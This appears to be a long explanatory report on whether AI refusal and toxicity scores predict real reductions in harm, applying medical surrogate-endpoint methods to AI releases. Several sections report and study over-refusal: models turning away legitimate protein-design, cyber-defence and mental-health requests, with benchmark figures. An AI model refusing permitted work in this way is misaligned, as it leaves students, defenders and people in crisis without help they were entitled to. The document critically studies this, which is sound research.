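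In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin introduced a version that was harder to abuse. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that many users switched to heroin, and that each opioid death the change prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Anyone who counted only painkiller deaths would have judged the new version a success.

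Misuse of AI for profit probably resembles the OxyContin case more than the gas one, because demand is persistent and the alternative is cheap and easy to find. A person in a suicidal crisis may be less likely to look for a second chatbot. Displacement should also be low when the safest model is far ahead of the others, because no other model is as helpful, but that lead may not last. *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, July 2026) reported that open-weight models were approaching the leading companies' models in hacking ability, and that underground markets were selling jailbroken models. Any estimate of s should therefore state its date and the specific kind of harm it covers.

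### Tests for over-refusal

Over-refusal tests measure how often a model declines requests it should have helped with. XSTest, an older benchmark, has 250 handwritten safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts, and safer models tended to over-refuse more on it. In a typical use of these tests, described in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a judge model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of responses with either refusal label.

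*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from ten public benchmarks and found nearly perfect scores on the older over-refusal tests. But a model that scores well on everyday prompts may still refuse often in specialist work.

RefusalBench shows how large that gap can be. Weidener's team wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set share the same task but have different targets: first an ordinary human protein, then a protein from a dangerous microbe, and then a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The table gives results from May 2026 for six of the 19 models.

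| Model | Refusals, human proteins | Refusals, most dangerous targets | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100.0% | 67.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, but it barely distinguished harmless targets from dangerous ones. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, although refusals for the most dangerous targets were already at 100%. Of the 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused, 21 were about ordinary human proteins. A reader who saw only the overall rate would have concluded that the model had become safer.

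The difference in the last column is also imperfect, because it counts every refusal on the most dangerous targets in a model's favor, even though those prompts describe legitimate research. The results reflect each company's whole service, including any filters, and newer models may behave differently.

### Who goes without help

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests, all legitimate, that student teams made while defending computer systems in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused or answered vaguely 12.2% of the time. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% for requests about analyzing malware.

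The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorized or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Removing those statements from the same requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers make similar claims. A model can't verify such claims from the text alone, so accepting them would also help attackers.

Refusals in a competition don't show that any real organization suffered a break-in. But over-refusal and displacement can compound each other in cybersecurity, because attackers can use any model that complies, while defenders often have to use the one their employer has approved.

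Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Most found the experience helpful, but most also said that safety measures, such as scripted warnings and referrals to professionals, disrupted it. Some felt rejected when they most needed support. One 18-year-old said, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". Another participant began avoiding certain subjects after the chatbot flagged a message. Someone who does this will trigger fewer refusals, but the developer will also lose the chance to notice that the person is at risk.

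*The Goldilocks Zone* (2025) describes a case in which changing one word determined whether ChatGPT helped. Asked how to think more positively while feeling "depressed", ChatGPT gave a detailed plan based on evidence. When the user was "suicidal" instead, it replied that it was not equipped to help and recommended talking to a professional or someone trusted. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that GPT-4o also used a nearly fixed sentence for its bare refusals, sometimes in reply to emotional messages. Newer models vary their wording and explain their refusals more.

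In the systematic review *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, 21 of 27 studies reported that chatbots were poor at detecting a crisis, so harm caused by safeguards does not mean that chatbots are generally too cautious with people at risk. The review also cites a study in which safeguards harmed users by ending conversations at critical moments. These studies document both failures but do not show how many injuries either one causes.

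Outright refusals of medical questions now seem rare. *HealMed* (2026) gave four models 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini-3-Flash none. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 0.44% overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, which together account for 14 of its roughly 16 refusals. An average across languages can therefore hide a problem that falls almost entirely on a few groups.

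Even a low refusal rate can affect many people. According to OpenAI figures quoted in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, tens of millions of users ask ChatGPT about health every day. If a model refused 0.06% of 10 million daily questions, there would be 6,000 refusals a day. Most of these users would probably find the answer elsewhere, so displacement would also reduce the harm from over-refusal.

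**People who mention particular groups.** Safeguards can protect some groups better than others. In an example from *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a model declined to write stereotypes about Mexican people but wrote them about French people. This is evidence of unequal protection from abuse, but not that people get less help when they mention certain groups. The closest evidence for that is the older finding that detoxified models wrote worse text about minorities. Testers could check current models by asking the same harmless question about many groups.

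### Safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a way to reduce over-refusal without increasing dangerous help. Developers had usually trained models to judge a request, then either answer fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

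Safe-completion training judges the response instead. In the main training stage, each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1 (this s is unrelated to the displaced share above). The model's reward is

reward = h × s.

A complete set of dangerous instructions might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A response that explains the risks, leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a safe alternative might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favors the third response. On the neutrally worded fireworks request, GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed the user to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

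This approach can lower both the refusal rate and the amount of dangerous help. Suppose two models each receive 100 ambiguous requests.

| | Trained to refuse | Trained on safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 60 | 20 |
| Safe, useful answers | 30 | 75 |
| Dangerous answers | 10 | 5 |

The score on a benchmark that counts only refusals as successes would fall from 60% to 20%, even though dangerous answers have halved. A falling refusal rate is therefore not by itself evidence of more harm, and a developer that uses safe completions needs a measure such as OpenAI's "not unsafe" rate.

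Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The second comparison is the better test of the method, because GPT-5 was also stronger than o3 in other ways. People then rated responses to 2,000 of the prompts, on topics related to illegal behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

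| | Same model, refusal training | Same model, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, OpenAI's judge model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model did worse in one respect, giving slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illegal activity.

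These ratings, like other ratings of text, do not show whether fewer people were harmed. A later and more cautious variation, *ALTSTEER* (2026), makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. Such refusals could do less harm to users while the refusal rate stays the same.

### Working out the net effect

The rule for combining these effects is

net harm prevented = harm prevented through this model − harm displaced − harm caused by the safeguard.

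All three quantities have to be in the same unit and cover the same period. Continuing the first invented example, suppose the requests are for help with hacking and each assisted attempt does $10,000 of damage on average. The 300 attempts that the model no longer assists account for $3 million of damage. Displacement of 70% cuts the benefit by $2.1 million, to $900,000. Suppose the new safeguard also refuses 2,000 requests from defenders, and 1% of these refusals leave a flaw unfixed at an average cost of $20,000. That adds $400,000 of harm and reduces the net benefit to $500,000, a sixth of the original $3 million.

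Each input also needs a range. For example, the first figure might range from $2 million to $4 million, the displaced share from 50% to 90%, and the harm to defenders from $100,000 to $700,000. If these are 95% intervals with independent and roughly normal errors, the 95% interval for the net benefit is about −$0.2 million to $1.2 million, and the chance that the safeguard did more harm than good is about 9%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the displaced share, which none of the AI studies above measured.

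The total can be positive even if some people are worse off, so the developer should repeat the calculation for each affected group. In this invented breakdown, small organizations rely more on the model for their defense.

| Thousands of dollars | Large companies | Small organizations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented through this model | 2,200 | 800 | 3,000 |
| Harm displaced | −1,540 | −560 | −2,100 |
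| Harm caused by the safeguard | −50 | −350 | −400 |
| Net harm prevented | 610 | −110 | 500 |

The safeguard benefits large companies and leaves small organizations slightly worse off. The developer might respond by giving verified defenders easier access instead of removing the safeguard. Attackers with weaker tools may choose easier targets, so displaced harm may fall on a different group from the one the safeguard protected. That harm should be counted in the results for the group that suffers it.

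Some harms can't sensibly be measured in the same unit. A developer whose safeguards prevent fraud but turn away people in crisis should report financial losses and injuries separately, because converting one into the other requires a moral judgment that readers may want to make for themselves.

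## Testing whether score gains predict harm reductions across releases

To predict how much harm its next score gain will prevent, a developer needs to know how score gains have related to harm reductions across many earlier releases, not just the net effect of one release. Medical statisticians have worked on this kind of problem since the 1980s.

### Prentice's criterion

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition in 1989. He called a surrogate valid if a test of whether the treatment changes the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it changes the target outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write the definition as

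f(S | Z) = f(S) ⇔ f(T | Z) = f(T),

where Z is the treatment a person received, S is the surrogate, T is the target outcome and f(S | Z) is the distribution of the surrogate among people who received treatment Z. In words, the treatment has no effect on the surrogate if and only if it has no effect on the outcome.

Checking this directly would take a large number of trials, so Prentice also gave four criteria that researchers can apply to one trial:

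1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the target outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the target outcome.
4. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment.

The fourth is the one people usually mean by "Prentice's criterion". In symbols, it is

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

Suppose a company studies chatbot users at risk of self-harm and uses whether a user gets a bad reply as the surrogate. The table uses invented data to compare an old model with two possible replacements.

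| | Old model | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who get a bad reply | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Injured, among users with a bad reply | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Injured, among the other users | 1% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Injured, among all users | 1.20% | 1.10% | 1.29% |

Model A halves bad replies and meets the fourth criterion, because a user's risk depends only on whether they got a bad reply. Model B also halves bad replies but fails the criterion, because its colder replies discourage some users from seeking help. Injuries rise as a result, which is another case of the surrogate paradox.

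The criteria are hard to use in practice. Buyse and colleagues point out that the second one requires a clear effect on the target outcome, and researchers who have already shown such an effect no longer need a surrogate. The fourth requires proof that the surrogate accounts for the whole effect, but a small trial can easily miss a remaining effect. Comparing people with the same surrogate value also partly undoes the randomization, as adjusting for chatting time did in the loneliness trial.

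### The proportion explained

In 1992 Freedman and colleagues suggested estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for, instead of testing whether it accounts for everything. Their measure is

proportion explained = 1 − β_S ÷ β,

where β is the treatment's total effect on the outcome and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If nothing remains, the proportion is 100%.

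Buyse and colleagues show how unreliable the proportion of an effect explained by a surrogate can be. In two ovarian cancer trials, they used time to cancer progression as a surrogate for survival. The total effect was 0.149 and the effect remaining after adjusting for the surrogate was −0.051, so the surrogate "explained" 134% of the effect (95% interval 73% to 195%). In a trial for an eye disease, vision at six months explained 61% of the effect on vision at one year, but the interval ran from −19% to 141%.

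The proportion is unstable because it is calculated by dividing by β, which is often small and poorly measured. Suppose the true total effect is 0.10 and the true remaining effect is 0.05, so the proportion is 50%. If chance adds 0.06 to both estimates, the result is 31%, and if chance subtracts 0.06 from both, it is 125%. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* notes that the measure is undefined when the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

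According to Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, the intervals tend to be wide unless the sample is large or the effect on the outcome is very strong. An AI developer studying rare injuries can expect neither a large sample nor a very strong effect.

### Two levels of association

Buyse and colleagues used data from many trials and separated two questions that the earlier methods had mixed together. A simple version of their approach has three steps:

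1. In each trial, estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate (α) and its effect on the target outcome (β).
2. Remove the effects of trial and treatment, then measure how closely the surrogate and the outcome still go together in the same people. The squared correlation is the individual-level R².
3. Plot each trial as a point, with α on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical axis, and fit a line. The R² of this line is the trial-level R², or the share of the variation in β that α accounts for.

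For ovarian cancer, the individual-level R² was 0.89 and the trial-level R² was 0.94, so the team accepted the surrogate. For the eye disease, the values were 0.48 and 0.69, and the team rejected the surrogate, although the older methods had been inconclusive.

The team had only four ovarian cancer trials, so it treated most of the hospitals in them as separate small trials, for a total of 50 data points. An AI developer could similarly split one release by country. This would show whether the link between score and harm differs between populations, but not whether it holds for other safeguards.

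The choice of unit can also change the estimated R². Molenberghs and colleagues analyzed five schizophrenia trials, grouping patients both by trial and by the 176 investigators who treated them. The trial-level R² was consistently higher when the five trials were the units, and they warn that fitting a line to so few points can make the fit look better than it is.

There is no agreed minimum for the trial-level R². Germany's agency for assessing treatments uses the same cutoff as Wallach's team, a correlation of 0.85 (an R² of 0.72), according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025).

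Validating a surrogate requires checking the slope and intercept of the regression line as well as R². *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) uses three conditions from earlier work by Daniels and Hughes. The slope should differ from zero. The intercept should be zero, so that when the surrogate doesn't change, the predicted change in the outcome is also zero. The points should lie exactly on the line, although real data never fit perfectly.

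### The surrogate threshold effect

Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, summarize two objections that the statistician Mitchell Gail and colleagues raised to relying on the trial-level R². The first is that it is unclear how far below 1 the R² can be before a surrogate stops being useful. The second is that unless the R² equals 1, some uncertainty about the effect on the outcome remains, however many people the new trial includes.

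In 2006, Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts some improvement in the outcome at a stated confidence level. To find it, researchers draw a prediction interval, usually 95%, around the fitted line. The threshold is the point where the interval's lower limit rises above zero.

The threshold is in the same units as the surrogate, so it is easier to use than an R². A developer could say, for example, that a release must cut benchmark failures by at least 40% before anyone should expect less harm. Molenberghs and colleagues add that the threshold should lie well within the range of effects observed in earlier trials, since a threshold outside that range requires a larger improvement than anyone has tested.

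### A surrogate that passed

Kidney disease research is a good example of this method. Kidney failure often takes more than ten years to develop, so researchers wanted to use a surrogate, which is how quickly the glomerular filtration rate (GFR) declines over three years. GFR measures how fast the kidneys filter blood.

In *A meta-analysis of GFR slope as a surrogate endpoint for kidney failure*, Inker, Collier and colleagues pooled individual data from 66 studies with 186,312 participants and 17 kinds of treatment. The target outcome was any of three events: kidney failure requiring dialysis or a transplant, a GFR below 15, or a doubling of blood creatinine, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail. It occurred in 11,396 participants (6.1%).

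In kidney trials, the trial-level R² between treatment effects on the decline in kidney function and effects on the target outcome was 0.97 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.00). A treatment that slowed the decline by 0.75 units a year reduced the rate of the target outcome by about 23% on average. The surrogate threshold effect was 0.44 units a year. According to Taylor and colleagues, European and US regulators now accept the rate of decline as a main endpoint in kidney trials.

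The researchers also checked whether the line could predict the result of a study left out of the fit. Nine of the 66 results fell outside the 90% prediction intervals, compared with about 7 expected by chance.

Laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, and the outcome included a doubling of creatinine, so the surrogate and the outcome partly share a measurement. When Inker and colleagues removed the doubling of creatinine from the outcome, the R² fell to 0.92 and its interval widened to 0.56 to 0.99. Half of the studies followed patients for less than three years, so the result does not establish what happens over ten years.

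A closely related measure, which ignores the first three months of treatment, did much worse. Some researchers prefer it because many kidney drugs change the GFR as soon as patients start taking them. In an earlier analysis of 47 comparisons, it had an R² of 0.96. When the team added 19 more studies, with a wider range of drugs and patients, the R² fell to 0.55 and the threshold was 1.26. If developers establish a link between refusals and harm using a few similar safeguards, it could weaken in the same way.

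### Why a benchmark score is harder to validate

Unlike GFR, which is measured for each patient, a benchmark refusal rate is measured for a model, so everyone who uses the same version has the same score. The score therefore has no individual-level association with harm, because it can't show which of those users is more likely to be injured.

A benchmark gives each model a single score, so in a trial that compares two models, knowing the score is the same as knowing which model a person used. Prentice's fourth criterion, that the choice of model has no further effect on harm once the score is known, then holds automatically, even if the new model injures people in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. The criterion therefore can't validate a benchmark. Nobody can calculate the proportion explained either, because adjusting for the score leaves no difference between the models to measure. That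 leaves the trial-level association between score gains and harm reductions, which takes many releases to estimate.

Bad replies in users' own conversations do vary from person to person, so researchers can study them at both levels. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes methods that need fewer trials. Researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's effect on the outcome, then combine the two. In the example above, model A reduces bad replies by 5 percentage points. If each bad reply raises the risk of injury by 2 percentage points, the model prevents 0.1 injuries per 100 users.

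The figure of 2 points is the weak part. Researchers can't deliberately give people bad replies about suicide, so they would have to compare users who happened to get one with users who did not. People in a worse crisis may write messages that are harder to answer well, and they are also more likely to be injured. The comparison would then exaggerate the harm that bad replies cause.

Correlating benchmark scores with incident counts across companies' models is confounded, because other differences between the companies also affect the result. For example, one company might run a companion app that attracts lonely people while another sells an office assistant, so their incident counts could differ even if their models had the same benchmark scores.

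| | Benchmark failure rate | Injuries per million users |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app, old version | 10% | 40 |
| Companion app, new version | 5% | 36 |
| Office assistant, old version | 20% | 8 |
| Office assistant, new version | 10% | 7.2 |

Within each company, halving the failure rate reduced injuries by 10%. But the new companion app has half the failure rate of the new office assistant and five times as many injuries per user. An analyst who only compared the companies with each other could wrongly conclude that refusals cause injuries. With a different mix of customers, the same mistake could make a benchmark that doesn't predict harm appear to predict it well. Companies also differ in press coverage, how hard they look for harm, and their other safeguards.

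Comparing the same company before and after a release removes some of these differences, but it doesn't account for other changes over time. The most reliable points for the plot therefore come from randomly assigning a company's users to two versions over the same period.

### Eight invented releases

Suppose a developer has made eight such comparisons. For each one, it knows how much the benchmark failure rate fell and how much the rate of a measured harm, such as hospital treatment for self-harm, fell. Each fall is expressed as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old rate to the new rate, so 0.69 means the rate halved and a negative value means it rose.

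| Release | Fall in failures (log units) | Change in failures | Fall in harm (log units) | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −10% | −0.05 | +5% |
| 2 | 0.2 | −18% | 0.10 | −10% |
| 3 | 0.3 | −26% | 0.00 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.4 | −33% | 0.15 | −14% |
| 5 | 0.5 | −39% | 0.05 | −5% |
| 6 | 0.6 | −45% | 0.20 | −18% |
| 7 | 0.7 | −50% | 0.25 | −22% |
| 8 | 0.8 | −55% | 0.10 | −10% |

The best-fitting line is

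fall in harm = 0.27 × fall in failures − 0.02.

A release that halves benchmark failures should reduce harm by about 15%. Score gains account for a little under half of the variation in harm (trial-level R² = 0.45).

To find the threshold, the developer calculates the lower limit of the 95% prediction interval. For a fall in failures of x, it is

−0.023 + 0.274x − 2.447 × 0.080 × √(1 + 1/8 + (x − 0.45)² ÷ 0.42).

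Here 0.080 is the typical distance of the points from the line, 2.447 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with eight points, 0.45 is the average fall in failures, and 0.42 measures how widely those falls are spread. The limit reaches zero at x = 1.25, a 71% cut in failures, but the largest cut among the eight releases was 55%. For another release with a 55% cut, the 95% prediction interval runs from a 4% increase in harm to a 35% reduction.

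The threshold can't be relied on for the refusal test in the Astra announcement. Failures there fell from 41% to 8.5%, or 1.57 log units. This is above the threshold of 1.25, but it is about twice the largest fall in the invented data, which don't show whether the line stays straight that far out. The lower limit also falls below zero again at x = 2.96, so a 96% cut in failures would not predict a benefit, although a 71% cut would. Molenberghs and colleagues note that the equation for the threshold can have more than one solution.

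The invented results compare poorly with the kidney data. For both columns, a positive slope means that a better surrogate goes with less harm.

| | Kidney studies | Invented releases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | 66 | 8 |
| Slope (95% interval) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.42) | 0.27 (−0.03 to 0.58) |
| Intercept (95% interval) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) | −0.02 (−0.18 to 0.13) |
| Trial-level R² (95% interval) | 0.97 (0.82 to 1.00) | 0.45 (0 to 0.87) |

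The two slopes are in different units, so only their intervals are comparable. The interval for the invented releases includes zero, so the developer can't rule out that score gains and harm reductions are unrelated.

Harm fell by an average of 0.10 log units, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.18. This is direct evidence that the releases, taken together, reduced harm by between 2% and 17%. The score gains may also help predict which releases reduce harm more, but the developer can't yet use them in place of measuring harm.

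One release can change the result a great deal. After seven releases, the analysis would have given an R² of 0.67 and a threshold of 0.65, a 48% cut that was within the observed range. It would have predicted a 23% reduction in harm from the eighth release. The measured reduction was 10%, and including the eighth release nearly doubled the threshold.

More releases would help only up to a point. With 30 releases that covered the same range and had the same scatter, the threshold would be about 0.7, or a cut of roughly half. With an unlimited number, it would still be 0.66 because the scatter around the line would remain, which illustrates Gail's second objection.

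### Noise in the harm estimates

These calculations treat all the scatter as real, as if each release truly reduced harm by the measured amount. In fact, each harm figure is an estimate from a limited number of injuries. If a release's two groups have a and b injuries and equal numbers of users, the standard error of the fall in harm is roughly

√(1/a + 1/b).

With about 620 injuries per release, split evenly, the standard error is 0.08. That is as large as the scatter in the invented data, so the true points could lie almost exactly on a line. The next table uses the same eight results and varies only how much of the scatter is due to noise.

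| Injuries counted per release | Share of scatter (variance) due to noise | Threshold (log units) | Cut in failures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far more than 1,250 | Almost none | 1.25 | 71% |
| About 1,250 | Half | 0.73 | 52% |
| About 620 | Almost all | 0.36 | 30% |

Counting fewer injuries gives a better threshold because the table holds the scatter fixed. Smaller counts are noisier, and if noise explains all of the scatter, the underlying relationship must be tight. With precise counts, the same scatter would be real, and the score would be a poor guide to individual releases.

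Eight data points give only a rough estimate of the scatter, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.18. If the true scatter is 0.18, noise of 0.08 leaves most of it unexplained. The developer should therefore publish the standard error of each harm estimate and show the threshold with and without the correction, instead of simply choosing the most favorable row.

Noise can also distort the correlation itself. Burzykowski, in *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, gives a formula for this:

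observed correlation = R ÷ √[(1 + κ_S)(1 + κ_T)] + ρ ÷ √[(1 + 1/κ_S)(1 + 1/κ_T)].

R is the true trial-level correlation. The surrogate (S) and the target outcome (T) each have their own κ, which is the variance of the estimation errors divided by the variance of the true effects. ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors.

The first term shows that noise makes a real relationship look weaker. If the benchmark is precise and the errors are unrelated, a κ_T of 2 reduces a true R² of 0.90 to an observed 0.30. In ten trials of advanced colorectal cancer treatments, correcting for estimation error raised the R² between effects on progression and on survival from 0.93 to 0.98.

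Because of the second term, noise can also create an apparent relationship where none exists. When both estimates are very noisy, the observed correlation approaches ρ, whatever the true relationship is. For AI, this could happen if a company used the same judge model to score the benchmark and to count harmful conversations. If a new model's style made the judge too lenient, both failures and harm would appear to fall. Hospital records or a survey would avoid this problem because their errors don't depend on the judge.

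### How technology firms choose proxy metrics

Large websites also want to know the long-term effects of changes without waiting for them. They run thousands of A/B tests, in which they randomly show people one of two versions of a product, and they can use past tests to check which early measures predicted later results.

In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combine several early measures into one prediction of a long-term outcome. Researchers use older data to learn how the early measures predict that outcome, then predict it for everyone in a new experiment and compare the groups' average predictions. In a job training experiment in California, a year and a half of employment data was enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years.

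The method depends on Prentice's fourth criterion, applied to the index rather than to a single surrogate. A chatbot company could build an index from bad replies, later conversations about a crisis, and answers to a short survey. But if a new model changed people's risk in some other way, the index would not reflect that change.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix* (2023) used a surrogate index to predict effects at day 63 from the first 14 days of data. It covered 1,098 versions from 200 tests and compared the conclusions with those from the full 63 days. They agreed about 95% of the time, but this includes cases where neither method found an effect. The index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the full data showed to be clear improvements.

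The Netflix test was also easier than the one AI developers face. The researchers predicted a measure from its own early values, such as later viewing from viewing in the first two weeks. The equivalent for a chatbot would be predicting nine weeks of injuries from the first two, which is much easier than predicting injuries from a benchmark. Netflix also records the outcome for every user, while a chatbot company doesn't learn which users go to the hospital.

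The practice is still worth copying. A company that keeps the results of every past experiment can check its proxies against them and stop using the ones that fail.

### Collecting the data

**Randomized staged rollouts.** Many companies already release new models gradually. If they chose the order at random, each rollout would provide one point for the plot. The developer would need to do the following:

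1. Before the release, run the same version of the benchmark on both models and write down the planned analysis.
2. Choose two models that both meet the company's safety requirements, and randomly assign eligible users to one or the other.
3. Keep the groups separate for long enough for the harm to occur and for someone to record it.
4. Count the people harmed in each group by the same method, without telling the people who count which model each person used.

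The third step conflicts with the pace of releases, since a company may want to replace a model within weeks. It could keep a small share of users on the old version for longer, but rare injuries are hard to measure in a small group. To measure harassment, it would have to randomize whole forums, as in the earlier abuse filter example.

A new model differs from the old one in more than its refusals, so developers would learn more about refusals by testing the same model with two versions of a filter or of its safety training. They should include small changes as well as large ones, because it is hard to estimate how harm reductions vary with score gains when all the gains are similar in size.

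One developer would need years to collect enough releases, but several could pool their comparisons in a shared registry. If four developers each ran four randomized comparisons a year, they would match the 66 kidney studies in just over four years. The registry would have to list every comparison before its results were known, or companies could leave out the ones that went badly.

Competitors can share such data, as drug companies have done in kidney research. AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis, Novo Nordisk and Takeda all supplied data for the analysis by Inker and colleagues, which the National Kidney Foundation and its sponsors funded.

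Pooling different safeguards could hide differences between them. Papanikos and colleagues describe this problem in advanced colorectal cancer. Delaying the cancer's progression was a good surrogate for survival in trials of modern chemotherapy, but the relationship was weaker when other researchers included newer targeted drugs.

Analyzing each kind of treatment separately avoids this mistake but leaves few trials for each. Papanikos and colleagues propose a compromise that fits a separate line for each kind of treatment but also uses information from the others. One version of the method uses less of that information for a kind of treatment whose slope looks very different from the rest. A registry could do the same for safety training, filters and account bans.

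A new law or a sudden change in a company's rules can substitute for randomization if it affects some people and not others. The study of Germany's law against online hate used this approach. If a chatbot company introduced a filter in one country months before another, researchers could compare trends in the two countries. If it applied stricter rules to users under 18, they could compare users just below the age limit with users just above it.

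Each policy change provides only one data point, and its estimate depends on the two groups being similar in other ways. The developer also has to record the benchmark score before and after the change. Otherwise, researchers may learn that the policy reduced harm but not whether the score would have predicted it.

### Ethics and control of the data

Random assignment is easiest to defend when nobody has good reason to think that either model is worse for its users. If a developer is confident that a new model prevents suicides, keeping some users on the old one is hard to justify. But if that confidence comes from a benchmark, the comparison is meant to test whether it is justified, and the arrhythmia doctors' confidence turned out to be misplaced. When a company can't give everyone the new model at once, a random order is also at least as fair as any other.

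Some protections should be in place before the rollout starts. An independent board should see the results as they arrive and have the power to stop the comparison if either harm or benefit passes a firm limit. Users should be able to decline to take part, and the company should ask for explicit consent before it links their chats to health records. Users who show signs of immediate danger should get the same help in both groups.

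No single organization has all the necessary data. AI developers know which model each person used and what it wrote, hospitals know who was injured, and banks know who lost money. Developers also have a commercial interest in the answer, so they should not be the only ones able to analyze the results.

Estimating the trial-level association requires only the benchmark scores and four counts from each release: the number of people in each of the two groups and the number harmed in each. The developer could send a list of participants and their groups to a trusted research center, which would match it with hospital records and return the counts without seeing any conversations or showing the developer any medical records. Studying the individual-level association is more intrusive, because someone has to connect each person's bad replies with that person's injuries.

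### Published evidence for refusal and toxicity scores

No published study appears to have estimated how well changes in refusal or toxicity scores predict changes in harm to people across releases. Without such a study, neither kind of score has a trial-level R² or a surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest score improvement that would predict less harm.

OpenAI's study of deployment simulation comes closest, but it compared test scores with models' behavior, not with harm to people. The study of the German law measured both toxicity and violence but provides only one point for the plot.

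A first study would be most likely to succeed with a fairly common harm that researchers can measure quickly, such as people leaving a forum because of abuse. Studying serious self-harm would require far more users and better access to health records. There will probably never be enough biological weapons attacks to fit a line relating score gains to harm reductions.

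## Deciding what a safety score can support

Developers publish refusal and toxicity scores with each release, and readers have to interpret them long before anyone has run dozens of randomized comparisons. Similarly, drug regulators often have to judge a treatment by an unvalidated surrogate, so they grade surrogates and limit what a company may do with each grade.

### How medicine grades surrogates

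Agencies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for often use three levels of evidence proposed by Oriana Ciani and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues describe the levels, and the last column of the table adds an AI equivalent.

| Level | Evidence in medicine | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (weakest) | A plausible biological mechanism | A reason to think that refusing malware requests stops some attacks |
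| 2 | Patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes | Users who get fewer bad replies come to harm less often |
| 1 (strongest) | In randomized trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome | Releases that cut test failures more also cut injuries more |

Level 1 evidence applies only to the disease, type of treatment and comparison that the trials covered. For example, LDL cholesterol predicts deaths from heart disease well for statins but less well for fibrates, an older class of drug.

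Many surrogates have much weaker support. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2025) reviewed 18 UK appraisals of cancer treatments that relied on 37 surrogates. The appraisals cited randomized trials for 11 surrogates, observational studies for 7, clinical opinion for 12, and no evidence for the other 7.

The FDA uses three classes, which it defines in FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*:

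- A **candidate** surrogate is one that researchers are still evaluating.
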